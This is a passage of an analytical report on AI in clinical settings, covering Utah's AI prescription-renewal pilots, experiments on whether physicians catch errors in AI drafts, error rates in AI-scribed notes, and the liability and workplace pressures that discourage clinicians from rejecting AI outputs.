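Utah's program has grown quickly and now includes a second company, Legion Health, which may renew psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants, but not antipsychotics or benzodiazepines. Its AI must stop and call in a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, mania or pregnancy. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, the AI must reach more than 98% agreement with physicians on the first 250 requests, which they review before release, and more than 99% on the next 1,000, which they review afterwards.

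Doctronic's early results, 91% or 97% depending on the measure, would have fallen short of Legion's 98% threshold. Doctronic's original agreement requires it to report agreement rates but sets no minimum. Legion's threshold is clearer, but if physicians often disagree with each other about renewals, as Utah's slides suggest, even an excellent tool might struggle to meet it when reviewers use their own judgment. The tool would easily meet it if reviewers simply accepted its recommendations.

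In the fall of 2026, Utah expanded AI prescribing from renewals to initial prescriptions. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a pilot in which Nolla Health's AI assesses photographs of an adult's face and prescribes a first treatment for acne. It can prescribe only preapproved creams and other topical treatments, and it doesn't treat severe acne. A physician approves the prescriptions for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the AI prescribes on its own and a physician reviews its decisions daily. After that, physicians check a sample each week.

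Even if the first 100 patients have no serious errors, the true rate of serious error could still be as high as 3%. That rate may be tolerable for acne creams, which rarely do serious harm, but accepting it would set a poor precedent for riskier drugs. Diagnosis also adds a source of error, whereas a renewal starts from a drug that a clinician once chose for that patient.

The state approved two other pilots at about the same time, but neither had begun by early October. August AI would renew routine prescriptions, and Expect Fitness would design pelvic floor exercise plans for women. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that all three pilots could eventually operate without human review. The state's slides mention about 40 more proposals.

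A 2024 Utah law lets a state office waive state rules for one company and one product, initially for up to 12 months, but Utah hasn't passed a law that makes AI a prescriber. Arizona and Texas have similar programs and Wyoming is preparing one, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*. Doctronic has talked to regulators in Arizona. By contrast, California's AB 1979 bans AI from performing licensed clinical functions on its own.

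However, a state can't waive federal law. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that federal law doesn't technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but that the FDA has signaled it doesn't plan to intervene. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that it is unclear whether the software in Nolla's pilot is a medical device that needs FDA review, and whether federal law lets anyone but a licensed human prescribe the treatment. The pilots may therefore depend on the FDA continuing not to intervene, which could change under a new administration or after a serious injury.

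## Whether reviewers catch errors

Utah plans to let most prescription renewals go out before a physician sees them, but for nearly every other clinical output, patients still depend on a reviewer to catch errors. Reviewers caught about a third of the errors in some experiments and nearly nine-tenths in others. Much of the difference seems to depend on whether they thought finding errors was their job.

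### Errors planted in drafts

In the experiment closest to everyday work, Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply to edit before "sending" it. Four drafts contained a factual error or a potentially harmful omission. The average physician missed two-thirds of the flawed drafts, and only one physician fixed all four, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Yet 90% of the physicians called the drafts trustworthy.

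*AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (epocrates, 2025) reports that 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians missed the error in each flawed draft, but only 35% to 45% of the flawed drafts were sent completely unedited. Some physicians must have changed the wording and left the error in. If reviewers catch only a third of errors, a tool that gets 5% of drafts wrong has a released error rate of 3.3%, rather than the 2% in the earlier example. However, four errors and 20 physicians from one hospital system are too few to give a precise figure.

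Doctors also leave in advice they wouldn't have given themselves. In *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), nine eye surgeons in India answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery. They wrote some answers from scratch and edited AI drafts for others. When they could edit the drafts directly, they changed only 34 of 144. One surgeon, who tells patients to wait two weeks before washing their hair, kept a draft's advice to wait one week because it was "not completely wrong".

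However, other surgeons in the study, who didn't know how each answer had been produced, rated the edited drafts as more accurate, more complete and safer than the answers written from scratch. They rated 14 of the answers written from scratch and seven of the edited drafts as harmful. The answers written from scratch were about a quarter as long, which partly explains the completeness scores. A reviewer who misses errors may still send a better answer than she would have written in the same few seconds.

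Reviewers do much better when their only task is to find errors. Gertz and colleagues introduced omissions, insertions, spelling mistakes and left–right mix-ups into a set of 200 radiology reports. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* reports that senior radiologists caught 89.3% of the errors, and other radiologists and trainees caught 80.0%. The comparison with Biro's physicians is imperfect, since a misspelling is easier to see than a missing warning. But doctors answering patients are also mostly judging whether a reply is good enough, rather than searching it for mistakes as a proofreader would.

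*For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, reports a similarly large benefit from checking notes produced by older speech-recognition software. Human review cut clinically significant errors in those notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Dictation software often makes obvious errors, such as a word that makes no sense in the sentence. A language model's mistakes are usually harder to spot because they read as smoothly as the rest of the note, and when it omits something, there is no wrong text for the reviewer to notice.

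### Wrong advice about a diagnosis

A reviewer can check a dose against a prescription but may not know the right diagnosis. In the summer of 2025, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of Lahore University of Management Sciences and colleagues ran a randomized trial of how bad advice affects doctors, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as the usual references. Half the physicians got unaltered recommendations, and the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three cases.

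Graders who didn't know which group a physician was in scored the physician's possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. Physicians who received flawed advice scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). The group with flawed advice put the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others.

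The physicians could choose whether to look at the AI's advice, and about 70% of each group did, according to NEJM Clinician. The average also probably understates the harm from the bad advice. If the bad advice lowered scores only on the three cases where it contained errors, scores on those cases fell by about 28 points.

Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that every participant in the trial had taken the course. The trial therefore shows that training didn't prevent the problem, but not whether untrained doctors would have done worse. It also had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation that suggests it is. The 223 health professionals who took part were much less accurate with wrong advice than they were unaided.

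### A traffic light for doubtful advice

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) then tested a remedy on 72 physicians with AI training. The design was similar. There were six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw a reminder of ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, and a numerical rating and traffic light for each recommendation.

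In the trial's registration, Lahore University of Management Sciences describes how the light works:

1. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each rate their confidence in the recommendation.
2. The software averages the three ratings.
3. The light is red if the average is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy on the medical tests, orange if it is higher but short of 100%, and green only at 100%.

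Suppose ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 80%. Ratings of 90%, 80% and 55% average 75%, so the light is red. Ratings of 95%, 90% and 85% average 90%, so the light is orange.

Physicians who saw the reminder and the light scored 7.6 points higher than those who didn't (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). That is encouraging, but the interval runs from a gain too small to notice to one about as large as the loss in the earlier trial. The same physicians got both additions, so the trial can't separate their effects. It's also hard to know whether the light made physicians think harder or just gave them something else to defer to. A doctor who dismisses every red recommendation without rereading the case is trusting three programs instead of one.

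Errors may also have been easier for the light to flag in the trial than they would be in a clinic, because people planted them and the three models rating the advice had no particular reason to share them. One of those models, GPT-5.1, also gave the advice. If ChatGPT had made the errors itself, GPT-5.1 might well have rated them highly, and the other two might have shared some of them, since language models tend to make some of the same mistakes. A trial using the model's own mistakes would be a harder test.

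Another possible remedy is to withhold advice that is likely to be wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with 259 clinicians in nine US states, who made treatment decisions for patients with acute respiratory failure. Wrong AI predictions made their decisions less accurate. When the software withheld those predictions, accuracy partly recovered and unnecessary treatment fell back to its level without AI. But clinicians then left more patients who needed treatment untreated, perhaps because they took the lack of a prediction as reassurance. This undertreatment appeared only in clinicians who hadn't used AI in practice before. Any system that flags some outputs and leaves the rest unmarked could have the same effect on new users.

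Evidence is mixed on whether explanations help reviewers catch errors. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* found that physicians corrected more of a model's mistakes on radiology cases when it explained its reasoning. Sánchez warns that an explanation written after the answer can make a wrong answer more persuasive. Both are plausible, since a flawed explanation helps doctors who check its reasoning but misleads those who trust an answer just because it comes with an explanation.

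### Earlier evidence from radiology

Radiologists studied this problem before generative AI reached most clinics. *Automation Bias in Mammography*, by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, reports a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked on a standard scale. The radiologists believed an AI had suggested a rating for each mammogram, but the researchers had made up the suggestions. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

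| Radiologist's experience | Correct ratings with a correct suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of these mammograms wrong. The result shows how strongly a trusted source can influence people, but it is not an estimate of errors in screening clinics, where software is wrong much less often and radiologists are assessing real patients.

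In other studies, experts resisted the AI's errors. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on brain scans, some of which the AI had wrongly flagged. Inexperienced readers called 63.3% of the wrongly flagged scans unremarkable without AI and 23.3% with it, while very experienced readers stayed at 63.3%. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, the odds of a correct final decision after a wrong first reading were about twice as high when that reading came from an AI as when it came from a person. This suggests that some doctors are more suspicious of software than of colleagues.

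Reviewers may be more easily misled when an AI misses something than when it flags something false. Sánchez describes a study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases. On cancers the AI had missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided to 39% with AI. Similarly, an AI summary that leaves out a symptom could lead a doctor to overlook it when she would otherwise have asked about it.

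Reviewers can defer to the software's mistakes and still do better with it overall, if it is right often enough. In a Swedish screening trial of more than 100,000 women, also in Sánchez's review, radiologists working with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard reading, and had 44% less reading to do.

### What is still wrong in signed notes

For AI scribes, the most useful figure would be the share of notes that still contain an important error after a clinician has signed them, but nobody seems to have published a reliable one. A clinical informatics fellow told The Hospitalist that there was no research on notes that clinicians had edited, and *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* says that work comparing real drafts with final notes is limited.

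Studies that compare AI drafts with signed notes mostly count what clinicians changed. According to *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, clinicians edit most notes before signing, and edit most heavily where the note gives their assessment and plan. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) found that clinicians' edits added expressions of uncertainty more often than they removed them, suggesting that the drafts sounded more certain than the clinicians were. These edits are good evidence that many clinicians read their drafts with some care, but counting edits can't show how many errors they missed.

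Unsigned drafts are better studied. In *One note in three*, a companion to their work on omissions, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) put 142 consultations through three commercial scribes. The consultations included recorded visits and invented scenarios, but no live patients. One AI model searched the 565 resulting notes for errors, and two models then tried to refute each candidate. At least one error survived in 31.3% of the notes. Many of the errors involved allergies or medication. Two of the products recorded physical examinations in their notes of telephone consultations. A clinician from outside the study checked 12 of the errors and agreed with all 12 findings.

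The scribes had no access to patients' records, but a hospital's own scribe often would. The share falls to 24.8% without the invented identities and dates that access to records might have prevented.

The measured error rate also depends heavily on what counts as an error. When Fox and colleagues rechecked a sample, the reviewing model upheld 9.3% of the suspected errors under a strict instruction and 79.0% under a lenient one. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained an error. If a hospital compares two vendors' published error rates, the difference may mostly reflect how each vendor defines an error.

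AI-drafted notes look better when doctors rate their own. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians assessed 356 of their AI-drafted notes and rated over 80% free of significant errors. But they assessed fewer than 5% of the notes they had made with the AI scribe, and could only report the errors they noticed.

Little is known about how many signed notes contain errors, and rough estimates vary widely. If 31% of drafts contain an error and doctors fix a third of those, as in Biro's experiment, about 21% of signed notes still contain one. If doctors fix 80%, as the less successful group of proofreading radiologists did, the figure is about 6%. Notes that doctors write themselves also contain errors. Fox and colleagues cite a study by a scribe vendor that found made-up content in 31% of AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes of the same visits.

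### What a missed error does later

Once somebody signs a wrong note, it becomes a source for later AI summaries. If the woman with heart failure returns to hospital, the next summary may draw on the discharge summary that lists 80 mg of furosemide. A doctor who clicks the source link will find a signed document, which looks more trustworthy than the day-two note that caused the mistake.

Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, tested how errors spread in this way. Their November study used the records of 300 hospital stays from before language models. A model wrote two new versions of a passage in each record, one that kept the original meaning and one that added a possible diagnosis that wasn't in the record. A second model then summarized the whole stay from each version. They counted the added diagnosis as carried forward only if it appeared in the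 summary of the version that included it and not in the other summary.

The summarizing model carried the added diagnosis forward in 24.6% of cases when it was one that often accompanies the patient's main illness, and in 16.1% when it was one that rarely does. For the related diagnoses, the rates for five other models ranged from 5.8% to 31.2%. The models nearly always presented the diagnosis as a possibility rather than a fact. Standard quality scores for the summaries barely changed, so a hospital that tracked only those scores would have missed the problem.

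A clinician on the team reviewed 24 pairs of summaries and judged that only 14 of the added diagnoses were unsupported. The model had carried forward seven of the 14, and the clinician thought five of those would probably lead to unnecessary tests or change the patient's care. The numbers are small, and the errors were artificial. The study also didn't test whether a doctor reviewing the second summary would delete the diagnosis. A doctor might leave it in, because "possible pulmonary embolism" looks like a colleague's sensible caution, and she would have to read the whole record to learn that no colleague had suspected it.

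AI text can also degrade later summaries even when it contains no specific error. When Liu and colleagues inserted AI summaries into the records, the next summary got slightly worse. Adding the same amount of text copied from human notes made little difference.

Some errors enter before the AI writes anything, and a reviewer has almost no chance of catching them. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, interpreters in simulated visits made 20 errors, and two AI scribes carried 11 and 12 of them, respectively, into their notes. Of the ten errors in translating what the patient had said, the scribes carried over eight and ten, respectively. A doctor who doesn't speak the patient's language hears the same mistranslation during the visit, so the draft matches her memory of it.

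### Experiments and ordinary practice

Experiments could exaggerate how often doctors defer to AI. In an experiment, a doctor working from a written case can't examine the patient, order another test or ask a colleague, and no patient is harmed if she is wrong. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, looked for signs that specialists were copying the AI's assessments. A program was barely better than guessing at distinguishing the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't. This is decent evidence against wholesale copying, but the trial included no planted errors, so it can't show whether the doctors would have caught one.

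Experiments could also make reviewers look better than they are. Qazi's physicians had more than 12 minutes per case, which few doctors get for a message or a note, and they knew someone would grade them. Errors were also unusually common, appearing in 22% of Biro's drafts, 30% of Dratsch's test mammograms and half of Qazi's cases. Someone who has just found a mistake has more reason to look for another than a doctor whose last 200 drafts were fine.

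The first problem probably matters more for diagnosis, because seeing the patient gives the doctor evidence that the AI didn't supply. For notes, summaries and messages, the experiments seem more likely to understate how much reviewers miss, because doctors often read only the draft and have many drafts to read.

### What better models change

Many of these experiments used models that are now well out of date. Newer models should make fewer errors, but reviewers may also become less vigilant, as AHRQ warns. The catch rates below are invented to show how much of the improvement could be lost:

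| Drafts with an error | Errors caught | Released error rate | Drafts read to stop one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 2% | 33 |
| 1% | 30% | 0.7% | 333 |
| 0.2% | 10% | 0.18% | 5,000 |

From the first row to the last, the share of wrong drafts falls 25-fold, but the released error rate falls only about 11-fold, which still makes patients much safer. But a small improvement in the drafts could be worse than no improvement. If the share of wrong drafts fell from 5% to 3% and reviewers responded by catching 20% of errors instead of 60%, the released error rate would rise from 2% to 2.4%.

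The last column is a reason not to have a doctor read everything. Reading 33 drafts to stop one error is plainly worthwhile if the errors are serious, but reading 5,000 appointment letters to stop one wastes a doctor's time.

The remaining errors will probably also be harder to notice. A better model is more likely to leave out one relevant remark from a long conversation than to invent a physical examination during a telephone call, which an attentive doctor would catch.

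When a model is right much more often than its reviewer, the reviewer's corrections also have a fair chance of making the output worse. In a trial by Goh and colleagues that Sánchez describes, 50 physicians worked through difficult cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, but GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Nobody tested why the physicians with access scored lower than the model alone, but they may have asked it poor questions or rejected good answers. BMJ Digital Health & AI's *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) describes further studies in which AI alone did better than people using the same AI, though on exam-like cases that don't cover all of a doctor's work.

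Reviewers may also lose the skills they need to check AI output. After four Polish centers introduced AI for colonoscopies, 19 experienced doctors found precancerous growths in 22.4% of the procedures they did without AI, down from 28.4% before. Sánchez treats this as an early signal, because the study covered only the three months before and the three months after the change, and the patients in the two periods may have differed.

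Hospitals will find it harder to measure how many errors reviewers miss as drafts improve. If one draft in 500 is wrong, someone has to recheck thousands of signed documents for an estimate. Planting known errors in a small share of drafts, as Biro's team did, would give an answer much sooner. The software would have to remove any planted error the reviewer missed before the document reached a patient, and a reviewer who expected planted errors might read more carefully than usual.

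## Whether reviewers are free to reject an output

Hospitals nearly always give reviewers the formal power to reject an output, but a reviewer who acts on an error may lose time, take on legal risk or get into trouble with her employer. If rejecting outputs makes a doctor late for every appointment, she will probably do it less often than she should.

### The minutes a rejection costs

Rejecting a draft usually takes longer than accepting it. Suppose a reply to a patient takes three minutes to write, and an AI draft takes one minute to check. A doctor who accepts the draft unread spends a few seconds, and one who checks it and accepts it spends one minute. A doctor who checks it and rejects it still has to write the reply, so she spends four minutes, one more than if she had never seen the draft.

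Editing can also use up the time a draft was meant to save. In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) trained models on most of a set of 146,000 portal conversations from a rural American health system, then tested the models' drafts on three sets of 100 to 300 messages. A program compared each draft with a clinician's own reply and counted what the clinician would have to add or delete. The best models would have reduced editing by only 25% to 26%.

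The drafts often gave advice where a clinician would have asked a question. Without special training or prompting, 2% of the models' replies included questions about symptoms, compared with 36% of clinicians' replies, and 82% proposed a treatment plan, compared with 19%. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* gives the example of a 32-year-old woman who took a drug for acid reflux and complained of constant nausea. The AI's draft was about adjusting her diet, but the physician asked whether she might be pregnant, which required a new reply rather than edits to the draft.

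According to Dartmouth's article, doctors may spend longer editing drafts than writing replies themselves. That is plausible, but Seegmiller and colleagues measured edits rather than time, and no clinician used their models on live messages. Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author, guesses that drafts won't help much until doctors edit less than 30% of the content. He thinks a doctor who has to change 75% might do better to start from scratch. The best models left about three-quarters of the editing, although that isn't quite the same measure. But Burdick says colleagues save about 25% of their time on shorter messages.

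Much of the editing seems to come from differences between clinicians, so the low match between drafts and replies doesn't mean that most of the drafts were wrong. When Seegmiller and colleagues used one clinician's reply as the draft for another, it reduced editing by only 24%. A busy doctor could reasonably skip some of the edits that come from these differences.

Even good drafts may not save time if the doctor checks them properly. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), three physicians reviewed 24 AI-drafted reports on how well patients were keeping to their treatment. They rated the drafts at 4.86 out of 10, where 5 meant as good as their own reports, and changed an estimated 8.3% of the content. They found one minor safety concern and no critical ones. But they rated the time saved at 4.79, where 5 meant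 no change from writing the report themselves, which usually took at least 15 minutes.

Zhang and colleagues call this an "accountability paradox". The physicians were responsible for every sentence, so they had to check them all, including the correct ones. This is a reasonable explanation, but the time result comes from three people's impressions, and nobody timed the work. One physician thought the tool was slower than writing, and another thought it was slightly faster. With practice, they might all have sped up, either by learning where to look for errors or by checking less carefully or not at all.

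Rejecting drafts becomes harder when managers have already filled the time that the software was supposed to save. Suppose the doctor in the first example answers 60 messages a day. Without AI, she needs 180 minutes. If she rejects a fifth of the drafts and accepts the rest after checking, she needs 96 minutes, so her manager gives her 84 minutes of extra appointments. Then an update makes the drafts worse, and she ought to reject half of them, which would take her 150 minutes instead of the 96 she has. She can work 54 minutes late, keep patients waiting or accept drafts she would have rejected the week before.

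Under the hospital's policy, the reviewer still has the final decision, and nobody has ordered her to accept any draft. But to keep her free to reject drafts, the manager would have to leave enough review time for difficult weeks, which means giving up some of the savings that justified buying the tool.

### A nodule the AI calls suspicious

Toro-Tobon's article in The BMJ, which argues that clinicians carry too much responsibility for AI's errors, includes an example about legal risk. A clinician examines a thyroid nodule, a lump in the gland at the front of the neck, and thinks it is benign. The AI flags it as suspicious. She can follow the AI and order a biopsy, or override it and leave the nodule alone:

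| | The nodule is benign | The nodule is cancer |
|---|---|---|
| She follows the AI | The patient has an unnecessary biopsy and perhaps surgery | The patient gets an early diagnosis |
| She overrides the AI | The patient avoids a needle and weeks of worry | The diagnosis is late, and the record contains a warning she dismissed |

Suppose that 5 of every 100 such nodules are cancer (an invented figure). If she always follows the AI, she finds the 5 cancers but sends 95 people for a biopsy they didn't need. Some of those biopsies will be inconclusive, and a few patients may have half of a healthy thyroid removed. If she always overrides the AI, those 95 people avoid a biopsy, but she misses the 5 cancers, at least for now. Many thyroid cancers grow slowly, so it isn't obvious which policy is better for patients.

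A doctor reviewing an AI's cancer warning clearly takes less legal risk by following it than by rejecting it. Patients rarely sue over an unnecessary biopsy that brings good news, but a patient whose cancer she missed may well sue, and the lawyer can show the jury the time-stamped warning. She is also responsible for a biopsy that goes wrong, but the warning gives her a much better excuse for having ordered it.

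Experiments with mock jurors suggest that a radiologist who rejects an AI's correct finding is more likely to be held liable for a missed diagnosis than one who didn't use AI. Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, asked 1,334 American adults to judge a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. When the radiologist hadn't used AI, 56% sided with the patient in the brain bleed case and 65% in the cancer case. When an AI had flagged the problem and the radiologist had disagreed, the figures were 73% and 79%. When the AI had missed it too, they were 50% and 64%, not clearly different from the results without AI.

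An earlier study, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), had 2,000 potential jurors judge physicians who received treatment advice from an AI. HIT Consultant cites it as a warning to medical groups. The scenarios varied whether the AI recommended standard or unusual care and whether the physician accepted the advice, and the patient was harmed in all of them. Jurors judged a physician more favorably for accepting a recommendation of standard care than for rejecting it. They did not similarly favor a physician who rejected a recommendation of unusual care and gave standard care instead.

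People in these experiments read a short description and answered alone, without hearing expert witnesses or deliberating with other jurors, so the percentages don't predict verdicts. The pattern still gives doctors a poor incentive, because they were blamed for ignoring good advice but got little credit for resisting doubtful advice.

### Who pays when the advice was wrong

Doctors' groups want to change this by shifting some of the liability to others. In October 2026 the AMA published a brief that divides responsibility among physicians, developers and the organizations that deploy clinical AI. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports the association's argument that physicians shouldn't have to stand between AI and patient harm when they have little control over how others build and install it.

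Bruce (2026) reports in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* that the brief also criticizes vendors' indemnification clauses, in which one side of a contract promises to cover certain losses of the other. A vendor can use such a clause to make a hospital or medical practice pay when somebody sues the vendor over an output, even if the fault was in the model. The doctor who reviews the output may never have seen the contract.

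License terms can matter more than any principle about who deserves blame. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a wrongful death case in Alabama involving software that screened for heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because its license agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. A vendor can therefore market the doctor's power to reject an output as a safety feature, then use it as a legal defense if the product fails.

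Morgan Lewis' *Terms and Conditions May Apply* (2026), a law firm's guide to these contracts, recommends dividing responsibility according to what caused the error. The vendor might pay for a defect in the model, and the hospital for connecting the tool to the wrong field in its records. In the furosemide example, the hospital would pay if the summary was wrong because it never gave the software access to prescriptions, but the vendor would pay if the software had the prescription and didn't use it. This is fairer than a blanket disclaimer, though the two sides may need months to agree on the cause.

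The KevinMD opinion piece *Clinical AI liability lands on you, not the vendor* (2026) argues that vendors who put all the risk on clinicians' licenses will lose the careful customers they most want. That argument may persuade a start-up, but it is less likely to persuade a large vendor whose AI scribe is part of the record system a hospital already uses.

A better contract still wouldn't remove the reviewer from the lawsuit. HIT Consultant points out that a medical group remains responsible to its patients whatever the vendor has agreed to pay. An indemnity helps pay the bill, but the doctor still has to defend her decision. Zhang and colleagues also cite a warning that malpractice insurance often excludes incidents involving AI.

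In November 2026 the AMA went further and called for state and federal laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product injures a patient even though the physician used it as intended. Bettelheim reports that the AMA also wants AI companies to carry adequate insurance, and hospitals, insurers and vendors to be responsible for harm from tools they require people to use. In one of the AMA's examples, an AI product makes a plausible recommendation based on incomplete laboratory results, and the physician may have no way to verify the recommendation.

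The argument for shielding doctors from liability is strongest when a tool is compulsory or its inputs are hidden, because the doctor could not reasonably have avoided the error. But a badly written shield could discourage doctors even more from rejecting an output. If the law protects a doctor who follows the tool "as intended" but not one who overrides it, she has one more reason to order a biopsy the tool recommends. A shield would have to treat careful review as part of the intended use and protect doctors whether they reasonably accept or reasonably override the output.

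### Protection from an employer

A nurse or doctor who overrides AI may also have to explain the decision to a manager. The Office of Senator Markey (2025) says in *Senator Markey Introduces Legislation Requiring Human Oversight of Health Care Decisions* that health workers are often unable to override AI decisions. It is hard to know how common this is, because an employer can discourage overrides without forbidding them, for example by having a manager ask why one nurse departs from the software twice as often as her colleagues.

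The *Right to Override Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill introduced by Senators Markey and Blumenthal, would require employers to let health professionals override AI when they judge that the patient needs it. An employer could not retaliate by firing or demoting them, denying them a promotion, or giving them a worse schedule or a bad performance review. The Labor Department could fine an employer up to $76,987 per violation, or ten times that for repeat violations.

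The bill also covers people who make prior authorization decisions for insurers. A medical director who approves an injection that the software recommended refusing would have the same protection as a nurse on a ward. This protection would matter at a company that expects its reviewers to stay close to the software's predictions.

However, the bill covers software that supports decisions by producing outputs such as predictions, recommendations or analyses. A tool that only drafts notes may fall outside it, so a doctor who rejects a scribe's note because it takes too long to fix might have no protection. The bill also doesn't protect anyone from a malpractice claim over an override, according to BillTrack50's summary, so the doctor with the thyroid patient would keep her job but could still lose the lawsuit.

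The Senate referred the bill to a committee on October 9, 2025, the day Markey introduced it, and BillTrack50 and LegiScan's *US SB2997* show no later action. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

California came closer to passing a law. The April version of AB 2575 would have banned retaliation against a worker for either overriding a tool or following it, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *AB 2575* (2026). Protecting both choices is sensible, because a nurse who expects blame for following a bad recommendation also isn't free to choose.

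Under the April version, a developer or hospital also could not have escaped a lawsuit by arguing that a worker's failure to override the AI was a "superseding cause", meaning a later event that breaks the link between the defendant's conduct and the harm. The provision would not have given the worker immunity.

The California Nurses Association and the state's Labor Federation co-sponsored the bill. Hospitals, insurers and the California Medical Association, the state's main doctors' group, opposed it, even though it would have protected doctors. The bill had many other provisions they could object to, including long disclosures about each tool and 90 days' notice before deploying a new one. Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2026.

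A nurse might still argue that punishing overrides violates AB 1979, the law on independent judgment that the governor signed instead, but that argument is less certain to succeed than one based on an explicit ban on retaliation. Unionized staff could negotiate such a ban in their contract and enforce it through the grievance process, but most American doctors don't belong to a union.

### The button, the reason and the second opinion

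Hospitals don't have to wait for legislation to make rejection easier, because much of the cost depends on the screen and the procedure around it:

| Design choice | Harder to reject | Easier to reject |
|---|---|---|
| Default button | "Accept" is already selected | The reviewer has to choose, and both choices take one click |
| Written reason | Only a rejection needs one | Both choices need one, or neither does |
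| Second person | A supervisor must approve each rejection | The reviewer can call a colleague when unsure |

Defaults can strongly influence doctors' choices even when opting out takes one click. Patel and colleagues reported in 2016 that a Pennsylvania health system changed its prescribing screen so that doctors got the generic version of a drug unless they ticked a box to opt out. Generic prescribing rose from about 75% to 98%. That default was a good one, but a default of "accept" would presumably influence a tired reviewer in a similar way whether or not the draft was right.

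The screen in Zhang and colleagues' study helpfully shows each passage beside the chart that supports it and lets the physician edit the text in place. But the session they describe ends with a button to approve and export the report, and they mention no way to discard the draft. As described, a physician who thinks the whole report is misconceived can only keep editing it or leave the page.

Requiring a reason only when someone rejects an output is probably the most powerful of these choices. In a 2016 trial, Meeker and colleagues tested a similar requirement: doctors who prescribed antibiotics for certain infections had to type a justification that would appear in the patient's record. Their rate of inappropriate prescribing fell from 23% to 5%, compared with a fall from 24% to 13% among doctors without the intervention. The requirement worked because doctors could avoid it by not prescribing.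 Likewise, a reviewer who must justify only rejections can avoid the work by accepting the output.

The national medical boards' guidance on AI has the same imbalance. Hospitals do need to know why reviewers reject outputs so they can fix the tool. They could get most of that information from a short menu with entries such as "outdated dose" and "missing symptom", which reviewers can complete in two seconds. When the stakes are high, hospitals could ask for a full explanation whether the reviewer accepts or rejects the output.

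A second person can make it easier or harder to reject an output, depending on whether the reviewer can ask for their advice or must get their approval. A junior doctor who thinks the AI is wrong about a chemotherapy dose may feel confident enough to refuse it after phoning a pharmacist. But if she needs a consultant's signature to refuse it, and the consultant is in surgery until six, she may decide that the dose is close enough and accept it.

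### When the AI was right

The main objection to letting reviewers freely reject outputs is that they can reject good advice as well as bad. In the g-AMIE study, physicians' edits made the AI's diagnoses worse more often than better. If that is typical of strong models, making overrides easier could hurt patients.

Suppose an AI makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 are wrong. A doctor overrides 40 of the wrong ones, but also 100 of the 950 that were right. Her patients end up with 110 wrong decisions, including the ten errors she missed. If she had accepted every recommendation, there would have been 50. When all errors are equally serious, overriding helps only if more than half of the overrides are correct, and here only 40 of 140 were.

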